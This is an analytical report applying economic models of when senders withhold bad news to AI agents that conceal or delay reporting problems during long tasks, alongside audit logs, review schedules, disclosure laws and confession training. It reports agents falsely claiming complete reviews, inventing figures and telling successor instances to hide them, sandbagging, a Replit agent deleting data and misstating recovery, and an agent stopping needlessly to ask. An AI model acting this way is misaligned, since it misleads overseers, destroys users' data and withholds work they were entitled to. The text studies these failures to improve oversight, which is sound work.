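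Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How Often Do Managers Withhold Information?*, apply the disclosure model to annual earnings forecasts. They estimate that managers face obstacles to disclosure 35 percent of the time, that a silent manager has information 24 percent of the time, and that the concealment makes investors 3 percent more uncertain about earnings. In the uniform one-date example, a silent sender has news 24 percent of the time if the probability of being informed is 0.42, and an informed sender then hides the worst 43 percent of news.

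*The dynamics of concealment* (Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues, 2022) uses a model in which managers build reputations over time. It estimates that 80 percent of American public companies manage information strategically, that managers know more than the market about half of the time, and that companies conceal information roughly 40 percent of the time. It also estimates that this concealment raises the market's uncertainty by just under 8 percent.

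The two estimates of the added uncertainty differ by more than a factor of two, so the choice of model matters, but both are fairly small. Companies often conceal news, yet investors end up only slightly worse informed, perhaps because they can infer something from silence and soon learn the rest from the earnings report. The estimates don't show how long managers hold any piece of news. The model would have to classify a manager who is waiting for the auditors to confirm a figure as either uninformed or concealing.

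### Do investors discount silence enough?

Investors seem to become somewhat more sceptical when a company says nothing. Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic estimate that, because of this scepticism, managers' concern for the share price reduces strategic withholding by a third. Investors also seem to think that a late report reveals less about the company's industry. UIC Business' *Timing Matters in Earnings Announcements* describes a study of companies that usually report before others in their industry. When one of them reports later than expected, its competitors' share prices move 24 percent less in response.

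The large falls after profit warnings suggest, but don't prove, that investors discount silent companies too little. If investors had lowered the price enough during the silence, the warning would cause a smaller fall. But even investors who discounted silence correctly would be surprised by a company whose news was much worse than the average silent company's. Prices also take time to adjust to a public warning. Jackson and Madura find that prices start falling about five days before the warning and continue until about five days after it, with no sign of a later recovery.

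In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who is informed and can see what each silent sender is hiding. King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller's Level of Information Is Unknown*, set up markets in which a seller might have information about an asset, and varied the chance that the seller was informed. Sellers broadly followed Dye's prediction that they would hide less as this chance rose.

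Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the simpler case in which everyone knows the sender is informed. The sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should show it, while a sender with a 1 gains nothing by either showing or hiding it.

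Senders showed high numbers and hid lower ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when they saw nothing. When asked, senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses hid more. The receivers' mistake was most evident when they did not get repeated feedback, apparently because people learn to distrust silence when they regularly find out what was hidden.

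Feedback may explain part of the difference between earnings and other news. Investors see every quarter the earnings that a silent manager did not forecast, so they have many chances to learn. A car buyer rarely discovers how long the maker knew about a defect, and learns nothing if the defect stays hidden.

In both experiments, the sender had only one chance to disclose each piece of news. The experiments can therefore test how much senders hide and how receivers interpret silence, but not whether people with bad news wait for a better moment.

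### What trust does to timing

If receivers trust silence too much, some news never comes out, even when everyone knows that the sender has it. Suppose the receiver's estimate is a mixture. A weight c goes to an estimate that ignores silence altogether, which is 0.5 for uniformly distributed news. The remaining weight, 1 − c, goes to the estimate of someone who interprets silence correctly. If an informed sender hides everything below x, that estimate is x/2. A sender whose news is exactly at the threshold must be indifferent, so

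x = c·½ + (1 − c)·x/2,

which gives

x = c/(1 + c).

With c = 0, the threshold is 0 and the sender discloses everything, as in the original unraveling argument. With c = 0.2, the sender hides the worst sixth of the news. Silence is then worth one sixth, although the hidden news is worth only one twelfth on average. Receivers therefore overpay for silent senders, so they lose from the concealment instead of uninformed senders.

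We can put the same mixture into the baseline model, where news takes 10 days to arrive on average. The threshold still falls over time, but it levels off at c/(1 + c) instead of zero. The table shows when a sender who already has the news discloses it.

| Value of the news | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | day 8 | day 9 | day 10 | day 18 |
| 0.25 | day 22 | day 25 | day 30 | never |
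| 0.1 | day 44 | day 67 | never | never |

A little misplaced trust delays bad news much more than mediocre news. With c = 0.1, news worth 0.4 comes out a day later than it would without that trust, and news worth 0.1 comes out 23 days later. The effect is small at first because even a suspicious receiver thinks most silent senders are still uninformed, and so values silence at not much less than 0.5. Weeks later, the suspicious estimate is close to zero, and nearly all the remaining value of silence comes from the trusting part of the mixture.

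The receiver could be equally slow to hear very bad news because the sender might never get any news. In the earlier example, where the chance of that is one in four, the threshold has the same lower limit, one third, as it does here with c = 0.5. The receiver in that example is right to give a silent sender the benefit of the doubt, and the estimate is correct on average. Here the estimate is too high, and a receiver who learned what silent senders had been hiding would lower it.

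A fixed weight is a simplification for share prices, because suspicious investors can profit by selling the shares of silent companies. Their selling pushes the price towards their estimate and reduces the effective value of c. A single receiver, such as a customer or an employer, has nobody to correct the mistake this way.

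## Do AI agents report the problems they find mid-task, and how late?

AI agents often don't report problems they find mid-task, and nobody seems to have measured how long they take to report the others. Studies from 2026 compare agents' final reports with the logs of their work. In the largest test of this kind, agents that left work incomplete hid this in four out of five reports. Few of these cases look like a sender waiting for a better moment. Sometimes the agent had not noticed the problem, and often it told the user something false, which senders in the disclosure models cannot do.

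People now leave agents alone long enough that the timing of a report can matter. In Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), a developer at Clio describes leaving Anthropic's model to work overnight on six code repositories. It ran for more than 18 hours. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), developers who delegate like this usually come back to a report and rarely follow the individual steps.

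### The agent as sender

Suppose an agent is working on a ten-hour task when a test fails, or when it finds a mistake or a wrong assumption in its work. It can tell the overseer at once or carry on. The overseer sees only the agent's messages, so if the agent is silent, the overseer can't tell whether it has found nothing or is withholding something, just as investors can't tell with a silent company. In the baseline model, v is what the result will be worth given what the agent has found, and the non-disclosure belief is the overseer's running estimate of v while the agent stays silent.

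The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real agents. Findings occur at a constant rate, after five hours on average, and their values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Under the formula for the disclosure date, a problem that cuts the result's worth to 0.4 would be reported by about hour 4. One that cuts it to 0.25 would be reported at hour 11, an hour after the task ends. The threshold at hour 10 is still 0.27, so the agent hands over the work without mentioning any problem that cuts its worth below that. Out of 100 such tasks, 63 end with the finding reported, 23 with a problem the agent found but didn't report, and 14 with nothing found.

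An agent that finds the 0.4 problem before hour 4 withholds it for 2.3 hours on average while continuing to build on the faulty part. If it finds a wrong assumption in the first hour and says nothing, the overseer may have to throw away nine hours of work.

The waits get longer if there may be nothing to find. Suppose one task in four would never produce a finding. The agent then holds the problem that cuts the result's worth to 0.4 until almost hour 7, and the threshold at the end of the task is 0.37. The agent therefore doesn't report a problem that cuts the worth to 0.35 before the task ends, though it would have done so just after hour 6 in the simpler case.

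### Where agents differ from the model's sender

The assumption that the discovery date is hidden carries over well from companies to agents. Other assumptions are less safe, including the assumption that evidence can be verified. An agent can write that all tests pass when they don't. If overseers ignored every claim that came without proof, as Grossman's buyers do, falsely reporting that the work is done would help the agent no more than silence. But Yang and colleagues note that the agent's report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. A false claim can therefore persuade a developer to accept work they would have questioned if the agent had said nothing.

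It is also unclear whether an agent cares what the overseer thinks at hour 4. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points out that training often gives a single reward for a whole run. An agent trained this way may behave as if only the final judgement counted, in which case the model predicts little about timing within the task. An agent with the 0.4 problem gets the same final estimate whether it reports at hour 4 or hour 10, so it has no reason to prefer either, while the 0.25 problem stays hidden in both cases. Agents may also not care about anyone's estimate and just repeat habits that training happened to reward.

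Agents can often repair a problem before they report it. A test that fails at hour 3 and passes twenty minutes later may not be worth reporting. The overseer loses nothing from the silence unless the repair only hides the symptom. Marinovic and Varas found that managers wait longer when a failing company may recover, and the same motive would apply to an agent that expects to fix its mistake. But an agent that is busy debugging would be silent for just as long, so a short delay after a failed test is weak evidence of motive.

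Finally, agents leave logs that show when each output reached them, so an overseer can tell roughly when an agent learned of a problem. A log can also show that an agent met no problem, whereas the uninformed senders in Dye's model cannot prove their ignorance. If overseers read every log, agents could hide little bad news by staying silent. Few do, so logs have so far mostly helped researchers, who can check afterwards what an agent had seen when it wrote its report.

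### Problems that never reach the report

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five file reviews, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Each review's files fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In the instructions, the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. They planted one to four defects in each set of files and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

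In 68 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The table shows what it then told the user.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of planted defects it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

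When agents left a review incomplete, they said so only a fifth of the time. False claims were almost twice as common as silence, so a model in which senders can withhold news but not lie leaves out the more common failure. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but they had warned their users.

If none of the complete reviews mentioned a gap, 988 reports mentioned none, and 622 of those (63 percent) came from incomplete reviews. A user who assumed that a report mentioning no gap came from a complete review would therefore be wrong more often than right.

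Models misled users in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unopened, it admitted this 41 percent of the time and otherwise claimed a complete review. Grok 4.6, from xAI, rarely made that false claim, but it didn't mention the unopened files in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna misled users most often, in 96 percent of its incomplete reviews. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than weaker ones.

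The agents were much better at reporting defects in the user's files than at reporting files they hadn't opened. When an agent had received all the relevant lines, it reported the planted defect 83 percent of the time. A sender protecting its own standing would show this contrast, because an unopened file reflects badly on the agent and a defect in the user's files doesn't. But inattention would produce a similar difference, because finding defects was the main task and reporting what the agents had covered was a side request.

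These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead users in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the reviews mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against that model.

The figure is lower in real conversations. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between developers and coding agents, against the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports. Some were minor, such as a claim that a list had infinite scroll when the user had to press a button to load more. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users objected, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved.

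*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described. In 679 cases, about 10 percent of the total, an agent misreported what it had done, and this count includes only the misreports that somebody caught. One user later learned that an agent had updated only 14 of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise.

In most of these studies, the problem was a shortcut the agent itself had taken. An external obstacle fits the disclosure model more closely, because the agent can hardly avoid running into it. Smyth and colleagues describe an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026), who gave agents broken tools, missing files or misleading sources. Those agents also concealed the obstacle and reported success.

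### What developers find in their own tests

Developers' own figures look better, at least for some models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the safety report released with a model, includes a test of whether a model summarises its coding work honestly. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The personal wiki jc-aiwiki reports that Opus 4.8 gave about 17 times fewer dishonest accounts than Sonnet 4.6, which would mean a rate near 4 percent if the tests are the same.

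Fable 5 did far worse in Smyth and colleagues' reviews, where it misled the user in 40 of the 53 runs in which it had left files unopened. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's figure concerns summaries of coding work, while the reviews tested whether an agent would admit it had skipped part of a long and tedious job. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a low rate on a single test is weak evidence about how it reports problems in general.

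Progress has not been steady at OpenAI either. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi reads that model's system card as showing large improvements in how often it presents a partial answer as complete and how often it invents tool results. For the November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary as saying that both were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Of the developer findings, this is the closest to silence in the disclosure models, because OpenAI describes the obstacles as known.

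Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes new alignment tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Opus 5.5 got the best overall score of any model on the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. Agents are most likely to fail, and so have something to report, on long or impossible tasks, but the overall score also covers many other kinds of behaviour.

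### Had the agent noticed?

Smyth and colleagues count a claim as false when the agent's own log contradicts it, so they don't have to guess at intent. This makes the counts reliable, but they mix concealment with carelessness, because an agent can make a false claim without having noticed the problem.

In several of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent seems to have learned of the problem only after its report. One agent told a user that its change would create some missing database tables. After the user restarted the server and saw the same errors, the agent re-examined its routine and found that the routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. Another agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository. It learned this only after the user asked why the original request still showed conflicts.

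How an agent learns of its mistakes depends heavily on the kind of work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), coding agents overlooked the error when reasoning in 76 percent of cases. They still solved 72 percent of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. So in coding, the arrival rate mu depends as much on the tests as on the agent. Agents that operate ordinary software through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 percent of the tasks. Because these agents have unsolved problems to report, they are probably the better subjects for a study of disclosure.

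The same paper describes agents that faked success, for example with placeholder results or a forged check. They did so most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check, where an overseer is least likely to find the fault independently.

Some agents miss problems because they don't look for them. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 886 internal sessions with Claude Mythos 5 and found that it skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. In the disclosure models, an agent that skips a check counts as uninformed, like a developer that has not searched its own logs, but the user is no better off.

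Users don't reliably notice problems that agents fail to report. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, and some saw agents repeat the same failed steps without recognising the mistake. Many users of the browser-based agent didn't notice the errors either.

### Losing track

An agent may also notice a problem and then lose track of it. During long tasks, the system periodically condenses earlier work into a summary, and a fresh instance of the model continues from there, as Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026) explains. If the summary leaves out a test that failed at hour 2, the instance that writes the final report won't have that information, even though the failure is still in the log. To the overseer, the agent will appear to have learned of the failure at hour 2 and concealed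 it.

The same difficulty arises when a main agent delegates part of the work to subagents, because it may know only what they report. Smyth and colleagues tested this with 1,200 further runs, half of which required the agents to delegate. Delegation led most models to open all the files more often. But in runs where files were left unopened, the agents failed to disclose this 83 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

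It is hard to say how much non-reporting comes from lost information. Limited context can't explain why agents left files unopened in these reviews, because everything fit in the context window. An agent might still lose track of which files it has opened over a long run, and a careful one would check its own record before claiming to have read them all.

### When the agent clearly knew

In a few documented cases, the agent had clearly noticed the problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* lists six examples of misbehaviour by its models that OpenAI published in September 2026. According to Origo, one model couldn't find the data for a financial table, so it wrote a hand-over summary instructing the next instance to invent plausible figures and mention the problem only if the user asked. In another case, the sources for a supplier database didn't match, and the model's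 summary instructed the next instance not to bring it up. NDTV's *AI Has A New Problem* describes a further case, in which a model failed to obtain county earnings figures, made them up and presented them as genuine.

These examples show that agents sometimes conceal known problems, but not how often, because OpenAI selected them. They also don't look much like the baseline model, because the instruction to speak only if asked involves no falling threshold and no later date at which the agent would volunteer the news.

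To a user, this kind of concealment looks the same as an honest oversight, because in both cases the agent admits the problem when the user asks about it. The admissions that Yang and colleagues collected could in principle include either kind, and a reader can tell them apart only by checking the log from before the challenge.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a well-known 2025 case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted 1,206 records of business executives on the ninth day of a project and created 4,000 fake user records. When the owner asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent wrongly said no. This case is harder to classify because the agent may have known the data was recoverable and hidden that, or may never have checked.

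### Sensible reasons to wait

Some delay helps the overseer, because an agent that stops to ask about every doubt takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save. *AutoBuddy* (2026) tests agents in a simulated workplace, where they must find tasks themselves and carry them out. GPT-6.1-Sol found almost 99 percent of the tasks, more than any other agent, but ranked seventh on finished work because it declined to complete many of them. On three tasks about a risk ledger, it stopped to ask in every run and scored 0.2 each time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored full marks in all nine of its attempts at them, so the questions were unnecessary.

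A score like this is fair to an agent that could have continued. But training agents on it without also including tasks where stopping is right might teach them to keep quiet about real obstacles.

Saving problems up makes sense when it spares the overseer more time in interruptions than it adds in rework. Suppose each interruption takes 15 minutes of the overseer's time, however many problems the message contains. An agent finds three minor problems, at hours 2, 3 and 4, and each adds 5 minutes of rework for every hour it goes unreported. Reporting each problem immediately takes 45 minutes in total. Reporting all three at hour 4 takes 30 minutes, 15 for the interruption and 15 for the rework.

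If the problem from hour 2 is a wrong assumption that adds an hour of rework for every hour it goes unreported, sending the single message loses 140 minutes. Reporting the wrong assumption at once and the other two problems together at hour 4 loses 35 minutes. An agent that batches sensibly therefore reports the worst problem first, whereas the sender in the baseline model holds it longest.

Overseers differ in how much they want to hear. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* found a full range of preferences on how agents should report progress, so a wait that suits one user might annoy another. If an agent knows its overseer's preference and follows it, its silence until the agreed time is not a sign of concealment.

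### How late are the reports?

No published study appears to measure the time between an agent's discovery of a problem and its first report of it. Yang and colleagues start timing only when the user first challenges the agent's report. From then on, agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded working time dealing with the problem, and half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes. These figures show how much extra work a bad report causes, but not how long before the challenge the agent found the problem.

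Studies of final reports also can't show whether an agent disclosed a problem late. If an agent finds that a file is missing in the first hour and admits it at hour 10, Smyth and colleagues' method would correctly count the report as honest, even though the overseer has lost nine hours in which to supply the file.

A case at Anthropic shows why the dates of an event, its discovery and its report need to be kept separate. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model in a test sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a website in Philadelphia. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The police were told 81 days after the tip was sent, but the company didn't know about it for the first 72. If Anthropic is right that the model was only producing what it took to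 be example content, the model had no problem to report.

A study of agents could establish the same three dates by planting problems in long tasks. Smyth and colleagues already record exactly which lines an agent needs to see to identify each planted defect, so the first date would be when the log shows the agent had seen those lines. The second is when the agent first reacts, for instance by rerunning a test or mentioning the fault in its working notes. The third is when it first tells the overseer. This works only if the agents can send messages during the task and the overseer can do something useful with them.

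The analysis should include problems that agents never report. Suppose agents report 40 of 100 planted problems after an average of 20 minutes and never mention the other 60. Counting only the reported problems would make the delay look short, even though most of the problems stayed hidden for the rest of the task. Researchers who study survival times handle this by recording the delay for each unreported problem as at least the time that remained in the task.

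Varying the severity of the problems and the hour at which they surface would then help tell the causes apart.

| Cause of the delay | Problems that wait longest | When the report comes |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic waiting | the most damaging | at an hour that doesn't depend on when the agent found the problem |
| Not noticing | the hardest to spot | soon after the agent notices |
| Losing track | those with the most work or hand-overs since | when something brings the problem up again, or never |
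| Sensible batching | the least urgent | at a milestone or together with other problems |

In the illustration, an agent that finds the 0.4 problem at hour 1 and another that finds it at hour 3 both report it at about hour 4. Agents that need only half an hour to confirm a problem would report at hours 1.5 and 3.5. Researchers could also tell some agents that the overseer expects findings to take ten hours on average rather than five. A strategic sender would then wait until about hour 8, while an agent that had failed to notice the problem would be unaffected.

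Automated checking could make such a study practical. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the log that preceded it. It caught 87 percent of the claims human annotators had marked unfaithful, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. It checks only whether a claim is true, so it would need to be extended to identify when the agent could have known better.

The time when an agent noticed a problem will remain the least certain of the three dates, because its notes don't record everything that affects its behaviour. Researchers can still place it between the time the evidence arrived and the agent's first visible reaction. If the agent waited a long time after that reaction to report the problem, especially a serious one it wasn't repairing, that would be much stronger evidence of withholding than any current study provides.

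## What gets problems reported sooner?

Problems should come out sooner if someone other than the sender can check when the sender learned of them, and if the sender fares better by admitting them than by getting caught. We have good reasons from the models to expect both effects. There is little evidence from practice, because studies of logs, legal deadlines and honesty training mostly measure whether a problem is reported and rarely how long it took.

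### Dated records

Kolb and Zhou conclude from their model that institutions can get information to receivers sooner by requiring timestamps. But a timestamp helps only once the sender shows the evidence. An agent's log is more useful because the overseer can open it without asking the agent.

This works only if nobody can rewrite the log undetected. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling which tools an agent may use, describes a common method. Every tool decision adds a numbered row to the log. Each row contains the previous row's hash and its own hash, a short code computed from the row's contents that changes if they do. If someone later edits row 40, its contents no longer match its hash or the copy of that hash in row 41. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute every hash from row 40 onwards, so the operator can store the latest hash outside the log, where nobody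 can alter it. If the log also records tool results, a hash stored outside at hour 3 proves that a failed test was in the log by then.

A log can pass this check and still leave things out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. The hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. So a genuine entry can prove that an agent had received a failed test result by hour 3, but a missing entry doesn't prove that it hadn't.

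So it matters who keeps the log. A user can solve most of the problem by storing an agent's log where the agent can't reach it. The problem is harder when a company is the sender and a regulator is the receiver, because outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs its own log, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

Companies already log what agents do. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cites Microsoft's audit logs for Copilot and other AI applications, along with several small projects that add tamper-evident logs to agents. But the experiment with the 28 cases tested only whether a log catches omissions. It seems to be an open question whether agents report problems sooner because someone else keeps the log. The answer probably depends on whether agents were ever penalized in training for reporting late.

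### Scheduled and random reviews

What follows about reviews is an inference from the disclosure models, since no test with companies or agents seems to exist.

A scheduled review that reveals only part of the truth gives the sender a reason to keep quiet until the review is over, like the public announcements that cause information blackouts. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a silent agent is hiding a serious fault, and an audit catches half of such faults. If the audit finds nothing, the overseer lowers its estimate to 18 percent. An agent that admits the fault the day before the audit gives up the chance to benefit from that lower estimate. If the audit catches the fault, the agent is no worse off than if it had confessed, unless there is a penalty for hiding it.

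Reviews at random dates remove only part of this motive. Senders still hold back some news in the hope of a good result, as they do when public news is unscheduled. A review that reveals everything removes that hope, but the sender then behaves as if no review were expected. Such a review makes reports earlier only if it comes with a penalty.

With a penalty, the choice between fixed and random dates depends on the penalty's size. Suppose that hiding a problem gains the sender the same amount every hour, that a review always finds a hidden problem, and that problems are equally likely to arise at any hour. The table shows how long a problem stays hidden on average, with the penalty expressed in hours of gain from hiding.

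| Penalty if a review finds the problem | Review exactly every 10 hours | Random reviews, 10 hours apart on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 5 hours' gain | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 20 hours' gain | 5 hours | 0 hours |

With fixed dates, a sender facing a penalty reports just before each review, so even a very large penalty cannot bring the average wait below five hours. With random dates, each hour of hiding carries a one-in-ten risk that a review finds the problem, so the sender reports at once if the penalty is worth more than ten hours' gain. If the penalty is smaller, the sender hides the problem until a review finds it. The wait is then longer than with fixed dates, because a problem is more likely to arise in a long gap between reviews than in a short one.

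An overseer with access to an agent's full log can easily make random checks that reveal nearly everything. Reviews of companies are more often scheduled and partial. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A developer with a minor or uncertain finding might hold it until the next summary. The law sets a separate deadline for serious incidents.

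### What starts the clock?

Legal deadlines differ in length and in what starts them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable investor. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, a company has four business days after it determines that the incident is material. IR-OS's *SEC 8-K Item 1.05* adds that the company must make this determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. For most other sudden events, the four days start at the event itself, according to the SEC's 2004 release *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date*.

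Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they establish that their system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, the period also starts when a developer learns facts that make it reasonable to believe an incident has happened.

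| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, material cyber incidents | The company determines that the incident is material | 4 business days | December 2023 |
| SEC, most other sudden events | The event happens | 4 business days | 2004 |
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
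| New York, RAISE Act (2025 text) | The developer learns of the incident, or of facts that suggest it | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; less for the gravest cases | In practice with the high-risk rules, from December 2027 |

A deadline that runs from awareness or determination relies on the reporter to say when the news arrived. In the baseline example, a sender who learns on day 1 that its news is worth 0.25 discloses it on day 22. A rule requiring disclosure within four days of awareness doesn't change this if the sender can claim on day 22 that it learned the news on day 18 and nobody can show otherwise.

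SB 53 does little to expose such a claim. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) lists the date of the incident among the report's required contents, but not the date of discovery. Suppose a developer finds an April incident in its records on 24 July and reports it on 8 August. The report is on time. The state can see that more than three months passed between the incident and the report, but can't tell from the report how long the developer had known.

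Employees may know when the company actually learned of a problem. LawAI notes that the reporting duties are legally binding, so the state's whistleblower protections cover staff who reveal a breach. In Marinovic and Varas' terms, this protection raises the chance that an outsider discovers the concealment. If concealment is also penalized, managers have more reason to report on time.

New York's wording makes it somewhat harder to delay the start of the reporting period. A developer whose staff had seen the warning signs couldn't wait for them to conclude that an incident had occurred. OpenAI dates its discovery of the Hugging Face attack to 20 July 2026 but had missed earlier signs, so a test based on facts might have started the period sooner. But the developer still has to learn the facts, so unread records wouldn't start the period.

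The SEC's cyber rule gives companies the most control over when the deadline starts. They can also disclose an incident voluntarily before deciding whether it is material, and the four days begin only if they later decide that it is, as Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity* explains. The medical technology company Stryker voluntarily announced an incident on 11 March 2026, said that it had not yet determined whether the effect would be material, and never filed a report under the mandatory rule, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the data vendor sec-api. Investors still learned of the incident, so giving companies control over the deadline does not necessarily delay disclosure.

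### Have the deadlines shortened delays?

Nobody seems to have measured whether these deadlines shorten the time between discovery and disclosure. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counts 41 companies that disclosed new cyber incidents from April 2024 on, 15 on the mandatory form and 26 voluntarily. The rule may have encouraged some of those 26 to disclose, but the four-day limit did not determine when they did so. Greenberg Traurig also notes that companies' later amendments often don't make clear when they discovered the additional information.

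American state laws require companies to notify people whose data has leaked, but these notices are becoming less useful for measuring delay. James Lee, who heads the Identity Theft Resource Center, says in IT Brew's *ITRC breach report reveals lack of detailed breach reporting* (2026) that they now largely omit when the breach happened and when the company found out. Seven in ten notices in 2025 also didn't give a cause, although nearly all did in 2020. Lee blames legal advice. Since some federal courts let people sue only if they have suffered actual harm, lawyers tell companies not to volunteer details that would help a plaintiff, and the discovery date is one of them.

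News of a problem may also never reach the company's executives. Austin's *Whose data breach is it anyway?* cites a survey of 200 cybersecurity experts in which 48 percent of security leaders said they had not told their own leadership about at least one material incident that year. Executives can't determine that an incident they haven't heard of is material, so the SEC's clock might not start. The survey comes from a security vendor, and the figure seems high, but it points to a weakness in any deadline that starts only when the company decides an incident is material.

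Outsiders won't soon be able to use California's reports to measure delays in reporting, because the public can't obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state will publish its own report on the incidents starting in 2027, which would be more useful for measuring delays if it gave discovery dates as well as incident dates.

### Rewards for owning up

Developers can also reward a model for admitting a problem. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to give a second answer, called a confession, after its main one. The confession lists the instructions the main answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and its score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on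 a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

During training, OpenAI's design removes the penalty that makes senders in the disclosure models hide bad news. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is then the easiest way to earn the reward. If a lie would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That is likely when a model has cheated on a test, because it can usually show exactly how.

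OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to label them with false word counts that the judge accepted. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers. But the confessions, scored by the same weak judge, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

Across OpenAI's tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. Because this figure counts cases where the model behaved well, the share of misbehaviour that it didn't admit must be higher. That share would be about 9 percent if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22 percent if it misbehaved in a fifth of them. OpenAI says that almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, such as when the model didn't realise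 it had made a mistake.

Barak and colleagues found that after a somewhat improved version of the training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to admit it clearly. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), where the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid failing a condition for release. They also warn that a model may confess honestly to what its overseers ask about and still not mention problems the overseers didn't think of. In a small independent reproduction, the blogger abhishuoza found that honest confessions depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work.

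None of this makes mid-task reports earlier, because the model confesses after it has answered. Barak and colleagues call confessions retrospective by nature. The same limit applies to *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), which found that models trained to admit factual errors also became more willing to reveal hidden objectives when questioned. Overseers could split a long task into two-hour stages and request a confession after each, an untested approach that would limit the delay to two hours if the agent confessed honestly.

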